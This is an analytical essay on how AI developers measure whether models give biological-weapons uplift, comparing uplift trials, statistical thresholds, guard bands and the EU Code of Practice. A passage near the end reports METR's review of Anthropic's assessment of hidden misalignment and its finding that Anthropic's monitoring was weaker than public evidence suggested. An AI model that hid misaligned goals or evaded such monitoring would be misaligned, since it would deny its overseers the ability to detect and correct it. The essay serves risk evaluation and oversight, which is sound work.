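Several AI developers have published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 covers substantial help to state weapons programmes. The ASL-3 safeguards make a model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). OpenAI has a similar framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the high-risk class for biology.

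Developers translate "significantly help" into test results because evaluators can't measure it directly. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes two kinds of test. A poor result on a rule-out test shows that a model is below the threshold. A good result on a rule-in test, which is harder to pass and more expensive to run, shows that the model is above it. On one pair of virology tasks, a score below 50% counts as ruling the ability out, a score above 80% counts as ruling it in, and anything in between calls for more evaluation.

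### What an uplift trial measures

The most direct evidence on biological weapons comes from uplift trials. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare the two groups' performance on a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity estimated, or the direction of the effect.

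Developers often state uplift as a ratio, which hides how many people succeed.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference in points | Odds ratio | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 30% | 75% | 2.5 | 45 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

Both rows show a 2.5-fold uplift. If 1,000 people attempted the task, the model would add 75 successes in the first case and 450 in the second. If a policy required a fivefold uplift before any action, the second case could never meet that threshold, because five times the 30% baseline is more than 100%.

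The ratio also depends on which tools the control group may use. Anthropic measures success relative to the tools available in 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, a model people could already use, to estimate how much risk Beam's release would add. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet, 30% with the existing model and 36% with the new one. The uplift is 3.6-fold against the internet and 1.2-fold against the existing model. The 1.2-fold figure is the right measure of a single release's effect. But if seven developers in a row each release a model 1.2 times as helpful as the last, the total increase is about 3.6-fold, though no single release looks important.

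### OpenAI's study of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early large trial. Fifty biology experts and fifty students answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers' accuracy from 1 to 10.

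Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that neither increase was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false positive, and 50 independent tests have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 would have to reach the 0.1% level.

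The correction makes the test much more likely to miss a real effect. Suppose a model raises scores by half a standard deviation, and each group has 25 people. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this about 55% of the time, but a test at the 0.1% level would detect it only about 9% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

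Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake because the study had one obvious hypothesis, that people with a model are more accurate. The correction guards against researchers trying many hypotheses and reporting the one that happens to work. Marcus is right about that hypothesis, because a single test of total accuracy, chosen in advance, needs no correction.

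Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks and compares this to five coin tosses that all come up tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the stronger experts happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would have done better on every task. He also points out that on one task, 4 of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and only 1 of 25 without it, a fourfold difference, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. And the correction is meant to guard against picking out the most striking of several tasks.

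Success on that task meant a score of at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's cut-off for greater concern. Marcus calls the cut-off arbitrary and objects that it throws information away, since a rise from 2 to 7 isn't counted. One reason to have a cut-off is that a plan with a missing step fails, so a rise in the average from 3 to 4 may add no danger. OpenAI got similar results with a cut-off of 7, and on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a stricter cut-off to be useful. Reporting both the average and the share of people who reached the cut-off, as OpenAI did, seems better than reporting either alone.

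OpenAI conceded that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, while in a test for danger a false negative can do far more harm. In an account of the dispute, Walsh (2024) asks whether researchers need to consider more than statistical significance in such experiments.

### Claude Opus 4 and the limit of 2.8

In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and five times or more would add significant risk.

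| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's result was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not meet the threshold and released it with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

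The trial could not have shown a dangerous uplift by the upper limit, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it means a gain of 80 points, because the largest possible gain was 75. Opus 4 needed a score of 70% to reach the lower limit, and it fell seven points short.

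How close that is depends on the figures after the ± sign, which Anthropic does not define. They could be standard deviations of individual scores, half-widths of 95% intervals, or standard errors. Each reading implies a different uncertainty for the uplift. If the two averages are *m*₁ and *m*₂, with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, then approximately

standard error of ln(*m*₂ / *m*₁) = √((*s*₁ / *m*₁)² + (*s*₂ / *m*₂)²)

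A one-sided 95% upper bound is the measured ratio multiplied by *e* to the power of 1.645 times this standard error. In repeated trials, this bound would fall below the true ratio 5% of the time.

| Meaning of ± | 95% interval for Opus 4 | Upper bound for Opus 4 | Upper bound for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, with nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.77 |
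| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

Opus 4's upper bound is above 2.8 on every reading of the sign, so the decision to add safeguards was sound. Sonnet 4's case is less clear because its upper bound is well below 2.8 on the first reading, barely below it on the second, and well above it on the third. Correcting for such small groups would raise the upper bound on the second reading above 2.8 as well.

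Sonnet 4 also scored in the middle zone on the virology tasks, at 55% and 64%. Anthropic noted that it was below the rule-in threshold, which is a weaker finding than being below the rule-out threshold of 50%. After three days of testing, Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to an earlier model and clearly below Opus 4. Their findings may well justify the decision, but it would then rest more on their judgement than on the numerical thresholds.

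The uplift is also a ratio of grading scores, not of successful attacks. Every participant made at least one critical error, so no plan would have worked as written. Every group therefore had zero complete successes, and the ratio of successes is undefined. Anthropic calls written plans a much weaker proxy for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

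### Novices in a laboratory

A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested the practical skill of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless one. All of them had the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous requests.

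The researchers had good reason to expect a large effect. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The researchers planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete all three core tasks. Only 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the model group (5.2%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

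With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the increase only about 36% of the time.

The trial found no significant difference, but other measures favoured the models. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they designed after seeing the results. It estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that models help at least a little.

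Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why the effect was small. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, better written advice may not help much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 used the right materials with the right method, so up to 41% of the people who could have succeeded did. Models had often given wrong advice at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's upper limit therefore applies to mid-2025 models and may be too low for current ones.

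### Failing to find a difference and ruling one out

"No significant difference" means that the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1. To rule out a dangerous difference, the whole interval has to lie below the dangerous value. No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but a large enough trial can show that it is smaller than a stated limit.

A trial on computer-based biology questions shows a third possibility. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. With a 5% baseline, the odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. The table compares four results with Anthropic's two limits, which Anthropic set for a different task.

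| Result | Ratio | 95% interval | Rules out no uplift | Rules out 2.8 | Rules out 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, experts on one task | 4.0 | 0.5 to 33 | No | No | No |
| Laboratory, all three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | No | Barely | Yes |
| Laboratory, growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computer-based questions | 3.6 | 2.4 to 5.3 | Yes | No | No |

The first three results are all "not significant", but they support very different claims. The result from OpenAI's study is compatible with a harmful effect, no effect or a very large benefit. The result for growing cells limits the uplift ratio to about 1.6, because success was common in both groups, which makes the estimated ratio precise.

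The second row shows how fragile a verdict can be when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues calculated their interval with a method suited to small numbers. The simpler logarithmic formula, used above for attack success rates, gives 0.22 to 2.83, which no longer rules out 2.8. If two more people with models had completed the tasks, that formula's upper limit would have been 3.7. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from about 9 fewer to 6 more successes per 100 novices, and 6 more could matter a great deal if many people tried.

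### Decision rules and guard bands

Metrologists have long had to compare uncertain measurements with limits, and in 2012 JCGM published a guide to doing so, JCGM 106. If the whole uncertainty interval lies on one side of the limit, the verdict is clear. When the interval overlaps the limit, the laboratory needs a decision rule based on the risks of a wrong decision, as the trade portal LabRulez explains for chemists.

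JCGM 106 separates the limit that matters from the acceptance limit, which a measured result has to meet. The simplest rule sets them equal, so an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. Guarded acceptance puts the acceptance limit on the safe side, and the gap between the two is the guard band. Guarded rejection puts the acceptance limit on the other side, so an item fails only when it is almost certainly outside the limit that matters. Traffic police reasonably use guarded rejection. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, they need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% confident that a driver was speeding.

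Suppose a developer decides that a fivefold uplift is dangerous, and a trial gives an estimate of 2.5. The estimate is only half the limit. Whether it clears the model under guarded acceptance depends on its standard error on the natural-log scale. With a standard error of 0.35, the upper bound is

2.5 × e^(1.645 × 0.35) = 4.4

which is below 5, so the model passes. With a standard error of 0.5, the upper bound is 5.7 and the model fails. The developer can also work backwards from the limit to find the highest estimate that would pass.

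| Standard error | Upper bound for an estimate of 2.5 | Highest estimate that passes a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.35 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 1.3 |

The guard band shrinks as the trial becomes more precise, which gives the developer a reason to run a larger trial. With a standard error of 0.35, the acceptance limit is 2.8, the same as Anthropic's lower limit. Anthropic took its figure from a threat analysis, not from this calculation, but the gap between 2.8 and 5 is wide enough for a standard error of up to 0.35. It would be wide enough for the Opus 4 trial if the ± figures were standard deviations or interval half-widths, but too narrow if they were standard errors.

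A trial needs more people when success is rare. If the success rate rises from 30% to 75%, estimating the log of the ratio with a standard error of 0.35 takes about 22 people per group. If it rises from 5% to 12.5%, which is also a 2.5-fold increase, the same precision takes about 212 per group. People succeed more often at writing plans than at laboratory work, so trials of planning need fewer people, but planning is further from the danger that the policy is about.

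### The two errors

Every decision rule trades the risk of accepting a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. ISO/IEC (2012), the same guide published under another number, calls these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. For an AI model, the public bears the consumer's risk and the developer bears most of the producer's risk. The table shows how three rules would treat two models whose true uplift is known, given a limit of 5 and a standard error of 0.35.

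| Rule | Model passes if the estimate is below | Chance that a model at the limit (5) passes | Chance that a model with an uplift of 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 2.8 | 5% | 17% |
| Simple acceptance | 5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Guarded rejection | 8.9 | 95% | almost 0% |

Treating a model as safe unless a trial proves it is dangerous is guarded rejection. This rule suits speeding tickets, where a false accusation is the worse error, but it would let through nearly every model at the limit. A larger trial reduces both errors. With four times as many participants, the standard error halves, the acceptance limit rises from 2.8 to 3.7, and the harmless model almost never fails.

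The confidence level should also depend on the costs. Let *P* be the probability that the model is over the limit, *H* the cost of missing this and *C* the cost of needless safeguards. Safeguards are worth having when *P* × *H* exceeds (1 − *P*) × *C*, or when

*P* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Requiring 95% confidence therefore means treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as needless safeguards. If a missed danger is 999 times as bad, the developer needs 99.9% confidence. The upper bound for an estimate of 2.5 then rises from 4.4 to 7.4, and the model fails.

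Taken far enough, this reasoning makes testing pointless. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the upper bound would be above 5 even for a model with no measured uplift, and the developer might as well add the safeguards without a trial. So the evidence needed depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. The safeguards for Opus 4 were, as Anthropic later described them, narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks. They had little effect on most users, so adding them on weak evidence made sense. A rule that blocked a model's release would need stronger evidence.

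JCGM 106 also makes assumptions that uplift trials do not meet. Like the GUM, it applies to quantities with an essentially unique true value, as ISO/IEC note, and it assumes that the measurer has corrected for known systematic effects. A model's uplift has no single true value, because it varies with the user, the task and the time available. No one knows how to correct a score on a written plan for the difficulty of laboratory work, either. A guard band based on sampling alone therefore gives only the minimum width.

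### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a wider allowance. It sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories are expected to define measurable risk tiers for the most capable models and to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that people bypass or disable.

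A confidence interval leaves out all of these systematic effects. In the worked example, suppose evaluators think that more skilled users could get up to 30% more uplift from the model than the participants did. Multiplying the upper bound by 1.3 raises it from 4.4 to 5.8, and the model no longer passes. The Code calls for a margin appropriate to the risk but does not prescribe a number or formula, and it allows both qualitative and numerical estimates. Two developers could therefore follow it and reach different verdicts on the same trial, but both would have to explain their margins.

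### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

For some dangers, nobody has a ratio to apply a margin to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated research, weapons, and models that might act against their developers' wishes. For such models, it argues through a chain of claims, for example that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

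Such words can cover a wide range. Suppose "very unlikely" means anything from 1% to 10%, and the mitigation fails between 30% and 50% of the time. The chance of harm is then between 0.3% and 5%, a factor of about 17. If the claims are not independent, the range could be wider still.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Based on unpublished examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker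 than the public evidence suggested.

The two findings are compatible because a best estimate can be well within the limit even when the evidence is too weak to rule out a much worse value. For example, an estimate of 2.5 can have an upper bound of 5.7. If a model seems safe mainly because its capability is limited, this reason for reassurance also weakens with each stronger model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

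METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to lie well short of the danger, like an acceptance limit with a guard band, so crossing it calls for action even if the risk is still low. METR's review of the previous report, from February, was more critical. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

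### Numerical limits or overall judgement

The strongest argument for numerical limits is that a developer can set them before it has a reason to want a particular answer. By the time it tests a model for danger, it has usually spent a great deal on it, and a result near the limit is easy to explain away. A stated limit also lets outsiders check the decision. Without the figure of 2.8, nobody could have worked out that Sonnet 4's clearance depends on what a ± sign means.

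Setting a limit in advance works only if the limit stays fixed. Anthropic's August report updated the thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Developers can have good reasons to do this, since a better understanding of a danger should change the limit. But a developer that revises a limit while judging models against it loses much of the limit's protection, so it should at least also report whether the models crossed the old limit.

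Critics of numerical limits can point out that nobody knows which number is dangerous. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was not yet clear what level of increased access to information would be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is one attempt to connect trial results with harm. Its forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. These predictions are opinions, but they tie a limit of 5 to a level of risk that people can debate. Someone who considers a 50% increase in that risk unacceptable would need a limit below 5.

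Individual tests can also go out of date or disagree. By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, its predecessor had already beaten the experts' average of 22% on a set of virology questions, so that threshold no longer separated one model from another. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than older models and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Yet it scored 83% on one of the virology tasks, above the rule-in threshold. Requiring a model to cross every limit would have cleared Opus 4, but treating any one crossed limit as decisive would have flagged its predecessor too, so the decision required weighing the tests against each other. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the outcome as a "precautionary and provisional action".

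Small trials are useful mainly as part of such a judgement. Reflection states that its comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 was not statistically significant, and that it used the comparison as one input among several. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the lack of significance as evidence of safety.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using judgement only to add caution. If a model's upper bound is over the limit, it gets the safeguards whatever else the developer believes. If the bound is under the limit, the model can still get them if experts find a danger that the trial missed. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 fits this rule, because the company added the safeguards even though the measured uplift was below 2.8. The rule would sometimes burden harmless models, but the developer could reduce that burden by running a larger trial. OpenAI similarly writes that it would not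 be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards.
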